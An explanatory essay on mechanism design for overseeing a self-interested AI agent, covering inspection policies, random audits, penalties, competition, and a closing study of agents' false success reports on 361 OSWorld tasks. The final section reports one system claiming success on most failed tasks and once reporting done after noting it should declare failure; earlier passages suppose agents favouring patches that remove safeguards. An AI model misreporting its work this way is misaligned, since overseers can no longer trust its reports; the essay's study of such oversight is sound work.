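If consulting the agent is free, a developer who chooses between two simple policies can secure at least one third of the best payoff that any policy could guarantee. Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove this for options with independent, nonnegative values, whatever the agent prefers and whatever it reports. The two policies are:

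- *Accept the highest mean.* The developer ignores the agent and adopts the option with the highest expected value, without inspecting anything.
- *Single proposal with inspection.* The developer inspects the option that the agent names, if any, and adopts it only if its value minus its inspection cost reaches a threshold announced in advance.

Neither policy uses the value the agent claims. Under the second, the agent affects the outcome only by choosing which option to name, and the developer learns the value by inspecting. The guarantee would be the same if the agent reported only the name of an option.

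### What the two policies secure

Let M be the highest mean among the options. Let H be the average value of the best option after subtracting the cost of inspecting it, counted as 0 when no option is worth its inspection cost:

M = max E[Xᵢ], H = E[max (Xᵢ − cᵢ)⁺].

The developer would earn H with an agent that shared their interests, named the best option net of its inspection cost, and stayed silent when no option was worth inspecting. In the running example, M is the 60 from option B. The net values are 90 or 0 for A, 55 for B, and 195 or 0 for C, so

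H = 0.1 × 195 + 0.45 × 90 + 0.45 × 55 = 84.75.

Accepting the highest mean earns M. A single proposal with inspection secures at least half of H, and the proof borrows the result of Kleinberg and Kleinberg for free inspection:

1. Replace each option with an imaginary one that is free to inspect and worth (X − c)⁺. A suitable threshold then secures half the average value of the best imaginary option, which is half of H.
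2. Return to the real options and require X − c to reach the same threshold. The same options pass, so the agent names the same favourite.
3. The developer pays for one inspection and receives X − c, exactly what the imaginary option was worth. If nothing passes, the agent names nothing and the developer pays nothing.

The last step assumes, as before, that an agent with nothing to gain does what is better for the developer. Because the threshold applies to the net value, an option that costs more to inspect must be worth more to meet it. With a threshold of 50, A would have to be worth at least 60, and B and C at least 55.

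M and H depend only on the odds and the inspection costs, so the developer can calculate both before hearing from the agent. If M is at least half of H, the developer accepts the option with the highest mean. Otherwise, the developer asks the agent for a single proposal. This guarantees the larger of M and H/2.

### Why no policy can guarantee much more

To express this as a fraction of the best possible guarantee, Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that no deterministic policy can guarantee more than M + H. They distinguish two ways of accepting an option, according to what the developer inspected beforehand. An option is accepted *without overinspection* if the developer has inspected neither that option nor any other that costs at least as much to inspect.

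If the developer adopts option i after inspecting an option that costs at least cᵢ to inspect, their net payoff is at most Xᵢ − cᵢ. This cannot exceed the best net value available, so these adoptions together contribute at most H on average.

When the developer adopts an option without overinspection, it has made only lower-cost inspections beforehand, or none. As the previous section explained, an agent that prefers options with lower inspection costs can make these inspections uninformative. Suppose this agent always takes an option that can be adopted without overinspection when one is available, and chooses the one with the lowest inspection cost. Whether it gets option i then does not depend on Xᵢ. If it gets option i with probability qᵢ, that option contributes qᵢ × E[Xᵢ]. The developer adopts at most one option, so these probabilities add up to at most 1 and the total contribution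 is at most M.

The agent might sometimes do better by passing over such an option for one it prefers, which it can get only with overinspection. Doing so removes some of the contributions just counted. No option has a negative value, so the total cannot rise, and M remains an upper limit.

The best possible guarantee is therefore at most M + H, while the simple choice secures the larger of M and H/2. M is at most that larger amount, and H is at most twice it, so the developer secures at least one third of the best possible guarantee.

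The proof counts only the cost of the competing policy's most expensive inspection, even if that policy makes many others. The guarantee therefore also holds when inspections share costs, as when several patches use the same test environment. The only requirement is that inspecting more options never reduces the total cost.

The fraction rises to one half if every option costs the same amount c to inspect. If some message gets an option adopted without inspection, an agent that likes that option best again limits the developer to the option's mean, which is at most M. Otherwise, every adoption costs at least c and the developer earns at most H. The limit is therefore the larger of M and H instead of their sum, and the simple choice secures at least half of it.

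This limit also gives the most that any deterministic policy can guarantee in the earlier example of 100 options, each worth 1 with probability 1%. All successes are equally good, so the agent's preferences among them do no damage and the developer earns all of H from a single proposal. At an inspection cost of 0.5, for example, H is 0.317.

### An example where the policy earns only a third

Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that their analysis of the simple choice cannot be improved. Suppose two long shots are free to inspect, and each is worth 100 with probability 1% and otherwise nothing. A third option is worth 1 for certain but costs 1 to inspect. All three have a mean of 1, so M is 1. At least one long shot succeeds with probability 1.99%, so H is 1.99. Half of H is 0.995, which is less than M, so the developer accepts an option unchecked and earns 1.

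A better policy is to inspect both long shots and, if both fail, accept the third option unchecked. This earns 1.99 + 0.98 = 2.97, so the simple choice achieves only 33.7% of the best guarantee. As the prizes become larger and correspondingly rarer, the share approaches one third.

The paper's abstract describes a stronger mechanism, which replaces "accept the highest mean" with the best optional-inspection policy. This mechanism also guarantees one third, since the best optional-inspection policy always earns at least M. According to the abstract, this fraction is tight too, but the example does not show that. The better policy in the example does not consult the agent, so the stronger mechanism would use it and earn the full 2.97.

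Part of the loss also comes from relying on a guarantee instead of calculating the payoff. A single proposal would earn 1.99 in this example, twice the amount the proof guarantees. A developer who compared 1.99 with 1 would choose the single proposal and secure 67% of the best guarantee.

One third is therefore a limit on this particular rule, and another easily computed rule might guarantee more. Hajiaghayi and colleagues suggest looking for a method that comes as close as desired to the best guarantee, as the approximation schemes do for optional inspection. They also conjecture that the problem may be strictly harder when an agent is involved.

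### What the agent adds in the running example

For options A, B and C, the simple choice is to accept B unchecked, because 60 is more than half of 84.75. This earns 60, but a developer who ignores the agent and searches optimally earns 78. A developer should therefore treat the payoff from the simple choice as a minimum and check whether searching without the agent earns more.

The developer could try to combine the agent's knowledge with B's certain value by inspecting A or C if the agent names one, adopting it if it works, and otherwise taking B unchecked. The table compares this policy with a single proposal whose threshold is 50.

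| Agent's order of preference | Single proposal with inspection | Inspect a proposed A or C, otherwise take B |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 72.5 | 75 |
| A, C, B | 79.5 | 81.75 |
| B first | 55 | 60 |
| C, A, B | 84.75 | 87 |
| C, B, A | 69 | 73.5 |

The combined policy always does better than the single proposal, because it saves the cost of inspecting B. Against an agent that prefers A, then C, then B, it earns 90 when A works, 195 when only C works, and 60 when both fail:

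0.5 × 90 + 0.05 × 195 + 0.45 × 60 = 81.75.

An agent that likes B best names B every time, and the developer earns 60. The combined policy beats searching alone only if the agent likes B least. A developer who knew that the agent liked B least could gain 3.75 or 9 by consulting it, depending on whether it preferred A or C. A developer who doesn't know the agent's preferences is guaranteed more by searching alone.

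No deterministic policy can guarantee more than 78 in this example, even when consulting the agent is free. If an agent that likes B best can get it before inspections have shown that both A and C are worthless, it will take B, and the developer will earn at most 75.25. If an agent that likes A best can get it while C might still be worth 200, the developer will earn at most 75. To avoid both losses, the developer must inspect C before allowing A, and inspect both A and C before allowing B, which is the order of the best search without an agent.

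The agent was far more useful in the example with 100 options, where it could point to a rare success that would have taken the developer too much searching to find. Here the developer can search the good options with little effort, so it loses more by letting the agent choose than it gains from the agent's knowledge.

### When consulting the agent has a cost

Consulting an agent may require computing time, access to data or effort to prepare the task. Let D be this delegation cost, and let P be the payoff of the best optional-inspection policy without the agent. Hajiaghayi and colleagues let the developer choose between searching alone, which earns P, and a single proposal with inspection, which guarantees H/2 − D. Finding the best search exactly is NP-hard, but the approximation schemes come as close to P as desired, so the discussion below omits the small margin.

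If the best policy involves consulting the agent, it also loses D, so it can guarantee at most M + H − D. Since P is at least M, this is at most P + H − D. If the best policy does not involve consulting the agent, it yields P, which the developer can match.

If D is a share α of H and α is less than one half, this guarantees a fraction of (1 − 2α)/(3 − 4α), which falls as delegation becomes more expensive.

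| Delegation cost as a share of H | Guaranteed fraction |
|---|---|
| 0% | 33% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 25% | 25% |
| 40% | 14% |
| Close to 50% | Close to 0 |

A second result covers expensive delegation, but its statement and proof use different conditions. The theorem states a guarantee of about one half whenever D ≥ H − 2P, while the proof assumes the stronger condition D ≥ H − P. Shin (2026), *Algorithmic Delegation*, a doctoral dissertation by one of the paper's four authors, repeats the theorem and proof with the same mismatch.

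The proof supports about one half under its own condition, that D is at least H − P. H − D is then at most P, so the best policy can guarantee at most 2P, and searching alone earns half of that. The theorem's weaker condition allows H − D to be as large as 2P, so the same argument limits the best policy only to 3P, which supports one third. If D is at least H, consulting the agent cannot improve the guarantee, because M + H − D is no more than P.

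These results leave a gap when the delegation cost is at least half of H but less than H − 2P. Hajiaghayi and Shin therefore describe the guarantees as applying when the cost is high or low, and they call the range in between a major open problem.

The rule can fail there, as the example with 100 options shows. Suppose each inspection costs 0.02 and consulting the agent costs 0.4. H is 0.621, so the proof's guarantee for a single proposal is negative, and under the rule the developer searches alone and earns 0.01. A single proposal would earn 0.621 − 0.4 = 0.221, or 22 times as much. As in the example with two long shots, the developer should, where possible, calculate what a single proposal would earn.

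The gap disappears if P is at least a quarter of H. If P is at least half of H, searching alone secures one third of the best guarantee whatever the delegation cost, because the best guarantee is at most P + H, which is then at most 3P. The running example meets both conditions, since P is 78 and half of H is about 42.

### Independence

The limit of M + H relies on the options' values being independent. If they are not, an easy inspection of one option can reveal the value of another that is hard to inspect.

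Suppose exactly one of eight patches works. The working patch is worth 100, and inspecting any patch costs 100. Three minor fixes, each worth 0 or 1, are free to inspect. They could share causes with the patches, so that each of the eight possible patterns of 0s and 1s corresponds to a different working patch. A developer can then inspect the three fixes and adopt the right patch without inspecting it, for a payoff of 100.

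The simple choice does not take this pattern into account. M is 12.5, the mean of any one patch, and H is less than 1, so the developer accepts a patch unchecked and gets an eighth of the possible value. With 1,024 patches and ten minor fixes, the share falls to 0.5%. The developer could again do much better by searching alone, but a good search is harder to find when values are correlated.

The guarantee for a single proposal also requires the options' values to be independent. The threshold argument assumes that learning that every other option fails gives no information about the value of the remaining one. Patches written by one agent may well violate this assumption, since a single mistaken belief about the code could make them all fail.

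### Commitment

A single proposal with inspection works only if the agent believes the inspection will happen. In the earlier example, a patch works 80% of the time. If the developer promises to inspect every submission, the agent submits only working patches, and the developer earns 0.8 × (100 − 10) = 72 on average.

Every inspection then confirms that the patch works. Once a patch arrives, the developer would gain 10 by accepting it without inspection. But an agent that expects this will submit broken patches as well, and the developer's average payoff falls to 40. The inspections are worthwhile even though they never find a fault, because they deter the agent from submitting broken patches.

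The developer can accept the option with the highest mean, or search alone, without making this kind of promise, because neither depends on what the agent expects. A developer who cannot keep to an inspection rule can therefore still guarantee P, but not the half of H that a single proposal provides. In the example with 100 options and an inspection cost of 0.02, the guarantee is 0.01 instead of at least 0.311.

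### Deterministic policies

The one-third guarantee compares the simple choice with the best deterministic policy. Hajiaghayi and colleagues point out that randomizing could help the developer, unlike in the usual versions of Pandora's box, because it can change which message is best for the agent. They leave randomized policies as an open problem.

The proof does cover one kind of randomness, although the paper does not mention it. It uses the same agent against every policy, one that prefers options with lower inspection costs. Suppose the developer picks one of several deterministic policies at random and tells the agent which one before it reports. This agent limits the developer to M + H under each policy, and therefore on average, so the simple choice still secures one third.

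The argument does not apply if the agent must report before it knows whether an inspection will follow. *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) studies a related model in which a principal chooses an action, can pay to inspect, and makes no payments to the agent. With full commitment, the principal does best by inspecting an intermediate group of agents with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. If random inspection also helps a developer choosing among options, one third of the best deterministic guarantee may be less than one third of what is achievable.

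### Options that can do harm

The proof also assumes that every option is worth at least 0, the value of rejecting everything. But a broken patch can easily be worse than no patch. Hajiaghayi and colleagues do not analyse this case, so the conclusions here are inferences from their proof.

Most of the argument survives:

- A single proposal with inspection still secures half of H, since harmful options fail the inspection and H already counts them as 0.
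- A developer who would have accepted the highest mean should now do so only if it is positive, and otherwise reject everything. M is then replaced by 0 whenever it is negative.
- Adoptions with overinspection still contribute at most H.
- The one-half guarantee for equal inspection costs still holds, because its proof never uses the assumption that values are nonnegative.

The argument for adoptions without overinspection can fail because the agent may pass over such an option for one it likes more. If it passes over such options mainly when they are harmful, the remaining adoptions can be worth much more than M.

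The one-third guarantee can then disappear. In one example, two patches, left and right, are each worth 10 with probability 0.9 and −90 with probability 0.1, so each has a mean value of 0. Each costs 10 to inspect. A third option is free to inspect and is worth 0 or 0.01 with equal probability, and the developer uses its value as a coin flip. M and H are both 0.005, so the simple choice earns almost nothing.

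The developer can do better by asking the agent to name a patch and then inspecting the coin. If the coin selects the left patch, the developer responds as follows:

- If the agent named the left patch, adopt it unchecked.
- If the agent named the right patch, inspect the left one. Adopt the right patch unchecked if the left one is harmful, and otherwise adopt nothing.

If the coin selects the right patch, the developer exchanges left and right in these rules.

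Suppose an agent always prefers the right patch but would rather have the left one adopted than neither. When the coin selects left, the agent names the right patch only if the left one is harmful. The developer therefore adopts the left patch only when it is worth 10, and earns 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (0 − 10) = 8 on average. When the coin selects right, the agent gets the right patch adopted unchecked, which is worth 0 on average. Across both coin outcomes, the developer earns an average of 4. An agent that prefers the left patch produces the same result with the sides swapped.

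This policy guarantees 4 if the agent's preferences are unrelated to the patches' values, but the supposed limit, M + H, is 0.01. The simple choice therefore does not secure any fixed fraction of the best guarantee.

The result changes if the agent may like a patch more when it is harmful, perhaps because the patch removes a safeguard that made the task harder. When the coin selects the left patch, such an agent names it even if it is harmful, and the developer's average payoff falls to 0.

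More generally, suppose the agent always gets the worst option that any message would lead the developer to adopt. If the agent could get some option without overinspection, the developer receives at most that option's value. If there are several such options, consider the one with the lowest inspection cost. Which option this is depends only on the values of options with lower inspection costs, so these cases contribute at most M on average, or 0 if M is negative. All other adoptions involve overinspection and contribute at most H. The limit of M + H therefore still holds, and so does the one-third guarantee.

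## Can random audits, penalties or competition make honest reporting pay?

In the earlier patch example, a developer who promised to inspect every submission earned 72 on average and paid 10 each time to inspect a working patch. The policies behind the one-third guarantee also never inspect at random, and their only penalty for a false claim is rejection. Suppose the developer can instead inspect each submission with probability q and punish an agent caught with a broken patch.

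Let an adopted patch be worth 1 to the agent, and let the punishment cost it x. Submitting a broken patch then earns the agent (1 − q) − qx on average, while staying silent earns 0. The agent gains nothing from broken patches once

q ≥ 1/(1 + x).

Without a penalty, every submission has to be inspected (q = 1), so random inspection saves nothing. If the penalty equals the gain from adoption, inspecting half of the submissions is enough, and the developer earns 0.8 × (100 − 5) = 76. If the penalty is nine times the gain, inspecting one submission in ten is enough, and the developer earns 79.2.

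The developer can also inspect less often by rewarding the agent for admitting failure. If the agent earns g for honestly reporting a broken patch, lying must earn it no more than g on average, so the condition becomes q ≥ (1 − g)/(1 + x). With g at one half and no penalty, the developer can inspect only half of the submissions, but has to reward the agent for a patch that doesn't work.

### Auditing the reports that would pay to fake

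Economists call this kind of problem *costly state verification*. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) considered an investor who finances a firm. Only the owner can see the firm's earnings unless someone pays for an audit. The two sides agree in advance which results will be audited and how much the owner pays after each result.

Without an audit, the payment cannot depend on the result, because the owner would always announce whichever result required the smallest payment. The owner therefore pays a fixed amount, or submits to an audit and pays less. Townsend proved, under two sets of assumptions about audit costs, that the best such contract requires an audit only when the result is below some cutoff. This contract resembles an ordinary loan, in which the firm repays a fixed amount unless it goes bankrupt.

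The audits target low results because the owner gains by understating earnings. An agent that wants its proposals adopted gains by overstating their value, so its high claims need auditing.

Townsend then showed that random audits can do better than guaranteed ones. Suppose a firm's owner owes the investor 40 if the firm earns 100 and 10 if it earns 20. The investor pays for audits, and an owner caught lying loses everything. An owner whose firm earned 100 keeps 60 by telling the truth, or 90 by claiming 20 and escaping an audit. If the investor audits a random third of low claims, lying brings no gain on average, since two thirds of 90 is 60.

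If punishments have no upper limit, the investor can make the audit probability as close to 0 as they like, but not 0, because the owner would then have no reason to be honest. The investor can improve on any such contract by auditing less often and punishing more harshly, so no optimal contract exists. Later models therefore limit the penalty.

### Several agents competing for one award

*Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) considers several informed agents instead of one. Each agent wants the same award, such as a grant, and only that agent knows how much the principal would gain from giving it the award. The principal cannot charge for the award but can check any agent's claim at a known cost.

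The best mechanism names one *favoured agent* in advance and sets a threshold. The principal subtracts the cost of checking from each claim and proceeds as follows:

- If no other agent's net claim reaches the threshold, the favoured agent wins without a check.
- Otherwise, the principal checks the agent with the highest net claim, who wins if the claim is true.

A lie succeeds only if nobody checks it, so its chance of success does not depend on the liar's true value. The principal therefore needs to check a claim just often enough that making it falsely wins no more often than the agent's least successful honest report. When all the other claims are low, the favoured agent wins whatever it reports, so checking its claim would not change the outcome.

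The threshold is the favoured agent's backup value minus the cost of checking that agent, and the best agent to favour is the one with the largest difference. Ben-Porath and colleagues note that their formula also appears in Doval's search model.

Suppose that three separate agents propose options A, B and C, and each wants only its own option adopted. The theorem assumes values spread continuously over a range, but the same rule works well here. Subtracting the inspection costs from the backup values gives 10 for A, 60 for B and 0.6 for C, so B's agent is the favoured one and the threshold is 60. The developer inspects C if its agent claims 200, otherwise inspects A if its agent claims 100, and otherwise adopts B unchecked. This earns

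0.1 × 195 + 0.45 × 90 + 0.45 × 60 = 87,

compared with 78 for searching alone, which was also the most that any deterministic policy could guarantee with a single agent of unknown preferences. Competition helps because the agents for A and C now have a reason to speak up when their options are good. If one model wrote all three proposals and wanted B adopted, it would claim nothing for A and C, and the developer would get 60.

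A fine further reduces how often the principal needs to check. If the award is worth 1 to an agent and a proven lie carries a fine of f, the principal can divide each checking probability by 1 + f. With f = 1, the developer in the example inspects half as often and earns 89.5.

Under this mechanism, an agent that is more expensive to check is more likely to be the favoured one, so agents may gain by making themselves harder to check. Ben-Porath and colleagues suggest that a principal may need to modify the mechanism where agents can influence the cost of checking.

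### When a liar keeps part of the prize

A principal who inspects before adoption can deny a liar the whole award. Often, though, the principal learns the truth only after the winner has enjoyed some of the benefit. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) studies a principal who learns the winner's true value for free after the award and can destroy a fraction c of the winner's gain.

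If the highest claim always won, agents with poor proposals would almost never win by telling the truth. They would exaggerate and accept the penalty, better agents would have to do the same, and the principal would be choosing at random. To prevent this, the worst honest report must win at least 1 − c times as often as the best one.

Suppose each agent's proposal is equally likely to be worth 100 or 0, and the principal can destroy half of a liar's gain. To keep agents honest, a bad proposal must then win at least half as often as a good one. With two agents, the principal can meet this condition by choosing the good proposal five times out of six when the two differ. The winner is then good two thirds of the time, compared with half if the principal chose at random and three quarters if both agents were honest without an incentive. Adding more agents doesn't raise the two-thirds figure,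 because a bad proposal must still win at least half as often as a good one.

Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk prove that when values are continuous, adding agents also stops helping beyond some number. With many agents, the best rule shortlists everyone who claims to be above a bar and some of those who admit to being below it, then picks the winner at random. With few agents, the highest claim wins, but the principal limits how high or low a claim can be.

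Competition is more powerful when the principal can see a proposal's true value for free before adopting it. Hajiaghayi and Shin describe a 2023 model of this kind, in which an agent gains only if the principal adopts its proposal. If the agents are alike and fully informed about one another, the principal can secure a fixed fraction of the best value without knowing the odds, which is impossible with one agent. Bechtel and Dughmi later assume that the principal does know the odds, and obtain a fraction that approaches 1 as the number of similar agents grows. More competitors can therefore improve the proposals, but in Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's model the size of the penalty still limits how far the principal can act on agents' claims.

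### A cutoff with no audits below it

Sometimes the developer has no single award to give and wants an accurate figure from each agent, such as the share of tasks it can complete. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) gives the example of students who mark their own home exams, where the teacher can call them in for a supervised retake. Each agent has a competence t between 0 and 1, reports a figure, and receives a grade. The agent tries to get the highest grade it can, while the principal wants the grade to equal t. A developer might use such a grade to decide how much work to give an AI system.

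They require a mechanism to meet three conditions:

- honest reporting is at least as good for an agent as any lie, whatever the other agents do;
- an honest agent never receives less than its true competence;
- no grade falls below −x, so x is the largest penalty.

Their mechanism has a single parameter, a cutoff g. An agent that reports g or less receives the grade g and never faces an audit. For a higher report t, the principal audits with probability

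(t − g)/(t + x).

The grade is t if there is no audit or the audit confirms the report, and −x otherwise.

To see that honesty is best, consider an agent that falsely reports t, and write q for the audit probability. If t is above the cutoff, the lie earns on average

(1 − q)t − qx = t − q(t + x) = t − (t − g) = g.

A false report at or below the cutoff also earns g. An honest agent receives the larger of g and its own competence, so it cannot gain by lying.

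With a cutoff of 0.5 and no penalty below 0, the principal audits 0.4/0.9 ≈ 44% of the agents that report 0.9. If the penalty can reach −1, that share falls to 0.4/1.9 ≈ 21%. A false report of 0.9 earns 0.5 on average in both cases.

The drawback of a higher cutoff is that weak agents receive higher grades than they deserve. For example, an agent with competence 0.2 receives a grade of 0.5. The table shows the trade-off when every competence from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

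| Cutoff g | Share audited, x = 0 | Share audited, x = 1 | Average overgrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 31% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 40% | 16% | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 7% | 0.125 |
| 0.75 | 3% | 2% | 0.281 |

Meir and colleagues prove that no other mechanism satisfying the three conditions offers a better trade-off between auditing and overgrading than cutoff mechanisms do. Whatever the distribution of competence, some cutoff mechanism audits no more agents than the other mechanism and overgrades no more, both on average and in the worst case.

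1. Take any mechanism that meets the conditions, and raise its punishment for a proven lie to the maximum. This leaves honest agents' grades unchanged and makes lying less attractive.
2. Let g be the most that a liar can now expect. Honest agents must receive at least g, or they would lie. The mechanism therefore overgrades at least as much as the one with cutoff g.
3. An honest agent that reports t and escapes an audit must receive at least t. A liar who reports t therefore earns at least (1 − q)t − qx. This cannot exceed g, so q must be at least (t − g)/(t + x).

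Choosing a good cutoff normally requires knowing the distribution, but keeping agents honest does not. Without that knowledge, a principal with n agents can set each agent's cutoff from the other agents' reports, which that agent cannot influence. Average overgrading then exceeds its target by at most 1/n, with no additional audits.

The mechanism works better when few agents are far below the cutoff. Meir and colleagues use the distribution of scores on the SAT, the American college admissions test, to calculate that auditing 20% of students would keep average overgrading below 5% of the grade, even if penalties could not push a grade below 0.

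### When an audit can be wrong about an honest agent

The cutoff mechanism treats any mismatch between the report and the audit result as a lie. An agent that correctly reports a 90% success rate would receive the full penalty if, through bad luck, it completed only 80% of the tasks in an audit. Meir and colleagues therefore consider audits that return a random score s whose average is the agent's competence. They now require only that an honest agent receive at least its competence on average.

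Their solution uses a *proper scoring rule*, a formula that gives the highest expected score for an honest estimate. In the simplest version, the principal audits an agent that reports r with probability r. The grade is r + 1/4 without an audit and 2s − 3/4 with one. An agent of competence t then expects

(1 − r)(r + 1/4) + r(2t − 3/4) = 1/4 + 2rt − r²,

which is largest when r = t. The agent has no reason to perform badly on purpose, because its grade rises with its audited score.

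Honest reporting requires far more audits when the audits are noisy. If all levels of competence are equally likely, this mechanism audits half of the agents and overgrades by 1/12 on average. With exact audits and the same maximum penalty of 3/4, a cutoff mechanism overgrades by the same amount but audits only about 11% of agents.

A more general version reduces both audits and overgrading towards zero as the permitted penalty grows, but Meir and colleagues do not show that it is optimal. They conjecture that when audits are noisy and penalties below 0 are not allowed, the principal's best policy is a mix of two crude ones, auditing everyone and giving everyone full marks.

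They also describe a mechanism that needs no audits when everyone is honest, even if audits are noisy. The principal must know exactly how many agents have each level of competence. If more agents claim some level than have it, the principal audits everyone who claims the highest such level. They call this a toy mechanism because a principal would rarely have such exact information.

### Would the developer still inspect?

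In the patch example with a penalty of 1, a developer who promises to inspect half of the submissions is tempted to break that promise, just as if it had promised to inspect them all. Once the agent submits only working patches, the developer gains by skipping inspections.

The agent will not always report honestly if it knows that the developer will do whatever is best at the time. The developer inspects at random only when inspecting and accepting unchecked are equally good, which happens when 5% of submissions are broken. In equilibrium, the agent submits about 21% of its broken patches, the developer inspects half of all submissions, and the average payoff is 71.6 instead of 76. Raising the penalty to 9 reduces inspections to one in ten but leaves the payoff at 71.6, because some submissions must still be broken for inspection to be worthwhile. A harsher penalty therefore benefits only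 a developer who can commit to inspecting.

Ahmadzadeh separates a regulator's promise to inspect from its promise about what it will do afterwards. In his model, the regulator sets a pollution limit for a firm that knows its own technology and can walk away if the limit is too strict. A regulator who can make both promises uses the random inspections mentioned earlier and rewards firms that prove honest with a more lenient limit. A regulator who can make only one, or neither, does best in an equilibrium without random inspection.

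A regulator who can commit to limits but not to inspections can still make inspection credible. She commits to a limit so strict that the firm would leave if its report called for an inspection and she didn't carry it out. She would then gain nothing, so she prefers to inspect.

A developer can use the same idea by making it impossible to release an uninspected patch. Once a patch arrives, inspecting it is worth 100 − 10 = 90 and skipping the inspection is worth 0, so the agent can expect an inspection every time. This restores the payoff of 72 without any penalty, which is still less than the 76 that random inspection could earn. The approach also fails if the developer can override the block when in a hurry.

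Payments create a further problem for random inspection. In *Clause for Concern*, by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, a customer pays a company for AI-written code but cannot see whether the company used a powerful model or a cheap one. The customer can test the code almost for free by compiling it, or learn more by paying a programmer to examine it.

In one of their examples, good work costs the company 1 and is worth 2 to the customer, who can tell it from worthless work only by paying 1 for an inspection. If the customer always inspects, they earn nothing after paying 1 for the work and 1 for the inspection. If the customer inspects 1% of the time and pays 100 whenever an inspection finds good work, the expected payment is still 1, but inspections cost only 0.01 on average. The customer then earns 0.99, and could earn more by inspecting less often and promising a larger payment.

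No best contract exists, as with Townsend's unlimited punishments. Garbuz and colleagues prove that there is a best contract if the customer cannot commit to inspection probabilities, or if work that passes an inspection never earns more than it would have earned uninspected.

### What repeated dealings add

In a continuing relationship, the principal can offer the agent benefits or withdraw them. *Trust with Evidence* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) models an agent who decides a new case in every period, such as a visa officer reviewing applications. The officer has to work to find out whether an applicant qualifies, and favours one decision regardless of the facts. The immigration authority pays a fixed wage and can audit cases at a cost, reduce the officer's workload, or fire the officer.

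The authority audits less as successful audits accumulate. At first it audits both approvals and refusals, mainly to make sure the officer does the work. Later it audits only the decision the officer favours, because an officer with a good enough record has too much to lose by guessing the other way.

The authority eventually lets a reliable officer skip some of the work. This leads to some bad decisions, but the prospect of skipping work makes the job more valuable to the officer, so the authority needs fewer audits in every earlier period. Ahmadzadeh proves that the savings on audits outweigh the loss from bad decisions however cheap audits are, although the officer waits longer for the reward when audits are cheaper.

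If the officer's bias is strong, the authority may also fire an officer who has done nothing wrong. Each unaudited decision in the direction the officer favours lowers the officer's standing, and after a long enough run of them the authority fires the officer.

An authority that can commit to its promises sometimes promises to let the officer stop working for good and still be paid, which reduces the need for audits beforehand. Without commitment, the officer can't rely on that promise, because an authority that expects no further work would rather fire the officer than keep paying.

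A principal who doesn't know the odds can also learn what to accept from a series of proposals. Hajiaghayi and Shin describe a 2024 model in which this works under a condition that rules out abrupt changes in payoffs, even if the agent looks ahead and might give up a proposal now to influence the principal's later rules.

### What could serve as a penalty for an AI system?

The penalty x is how much the party that chooses the report loses if a lie is proven. For a company that sells AI services, the loss can be money. Garbuz and colleagues treat the company as the agent in their contracts because it pays for computing and decides which model to run.

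Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, also consider an agent that chooses a model and how much computing to use on each task. The customer pays the agent a share of the value of correct answers, and checking the answers is free in the main model. In one experiment, the agent chose between two small Llama models for mathematics problems, and the larger one cost four times as much per token. The theory predicted that the agent would switch to the larger model at a share of about 37%, and a learning algorithm in the agent's role switched at about 41%.

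These payments reach whoever runs the model. They can give a company a reason to use a better model or to test the model's claims, but neither paper includes a payment or fine that would motivate the language model itself. The visa officer's incentives don't necessarily apply to a language model either, since they depend on someone who dislikes effort and wants to keep the job.

Rejection, which corresponds to x = 0, is easier to apply because it requires only that the AI system's reports respond to whether the developer adopts its proposals. In that case, the developer can still use the cutoff mechanism, with more audits, or let separate agents compete. In the patch example, the developer has to inspect every submission unless admitting that a patch is broken earns some reward.

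## How accurate are AI agents' self-reports, and which false ones can a test expose?

The theory so far has assumed an agent that knows what its work is worth and reports whatever serves it best. Actual AI agents also make false reports for simpler reasons, such as failing to notice that something went wrong. It helps to separate three cases:

- *Error*: the report is false, but it matches the information the agent had.
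- *Miscalibration*: the agent's stated confidence is systematically too high or too low. For example, it succeeds on 70% of the tasks for which it reports 90% confidence.
- *Strategic misreporting*: the report departs from the agent's own information because of what the report will get it.

If false reports are honest errors, a developer can measure how often the agent's claims of success are false and use that rate to decide whether to inspect. If the false reports are strategic, the rate can change as soon as the developer acts on it, as in the earlier patch example.

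The three cases also need different evidence. One report and its outcome are enough to show that a claim was false. Detecting miscalibration requires many reports with stated probabilities. A researcher must know what information the agent had and why a false report would benefit it to establish strategic misreporting.

### Success claims on 361 computer tasks

In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) tested two AI systems on the same 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates a desktop computer. A program scores each task, so the researchers could compare each system's claims with the outcomes. The stronger system used qwen3.7-plus in three roles: checking whether the task was possible, planning it and carrying it out. The weaker system was UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model.

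| | Stronger system | Weaker system |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 290 (80%) | 113 (31%) |
| Success claims | 331 | 214 |
| Success claims that were right | 267 (80.7%) | 96 (44.9%) |
| Failed tasks that ended in a success claim | 64 of 71 (90%) | 118 of 248 (48%) |
| Declared failures | 0 | 142 |

The stronger system's 80.7% mostly reflects how often it succeeds. It failed on 19.7% of all tasks and on 19.3% of the tasks where it claimed success, so a developer could learn almost nothing from the claim. The weaker system failed on 68.7% of all tasks and on 55.1% of those where it claimed success. Its claims were more informative even though they were wrong more often. With the costs in the patch example, inspection is worthwhile whenever the failure rate is above 5%, so a developer should inspect either system's work whatever it claims.

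Kumar and colleagues conclude that greater capability removed the willingness to report trouble, but the step limit and uncounted refusals may explain at least part of the difference in declared failures. The weaker system reached its 100-step limit on 147 tasks, exactly the number that did not end in a success claim. Its 142 declared failures therefore probably came when it ran out of steps, which happened to the stronger system only six times. The stronger system also refused 20 of the 27 impossible tasks before starting work, and the count of declared failures excludes these refusals.

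Even so, the part of the stronger system that carried out the tasks had a tool for declaring failure and never used it in about 9,100 calls. Of its 64 false success claims, 61 mentioned no obstacle. Its written reasoning sometimes acknowledged problems that its reports left out. In one failed run, the model wrote that it should declare the task infeasible, then reported it as done. This does not show that the model was trying to mislead anyone, and Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of strategic deception. Their study shows that the system made false claims, but it cannot measure calibration in detail because the claims came without probabilities.

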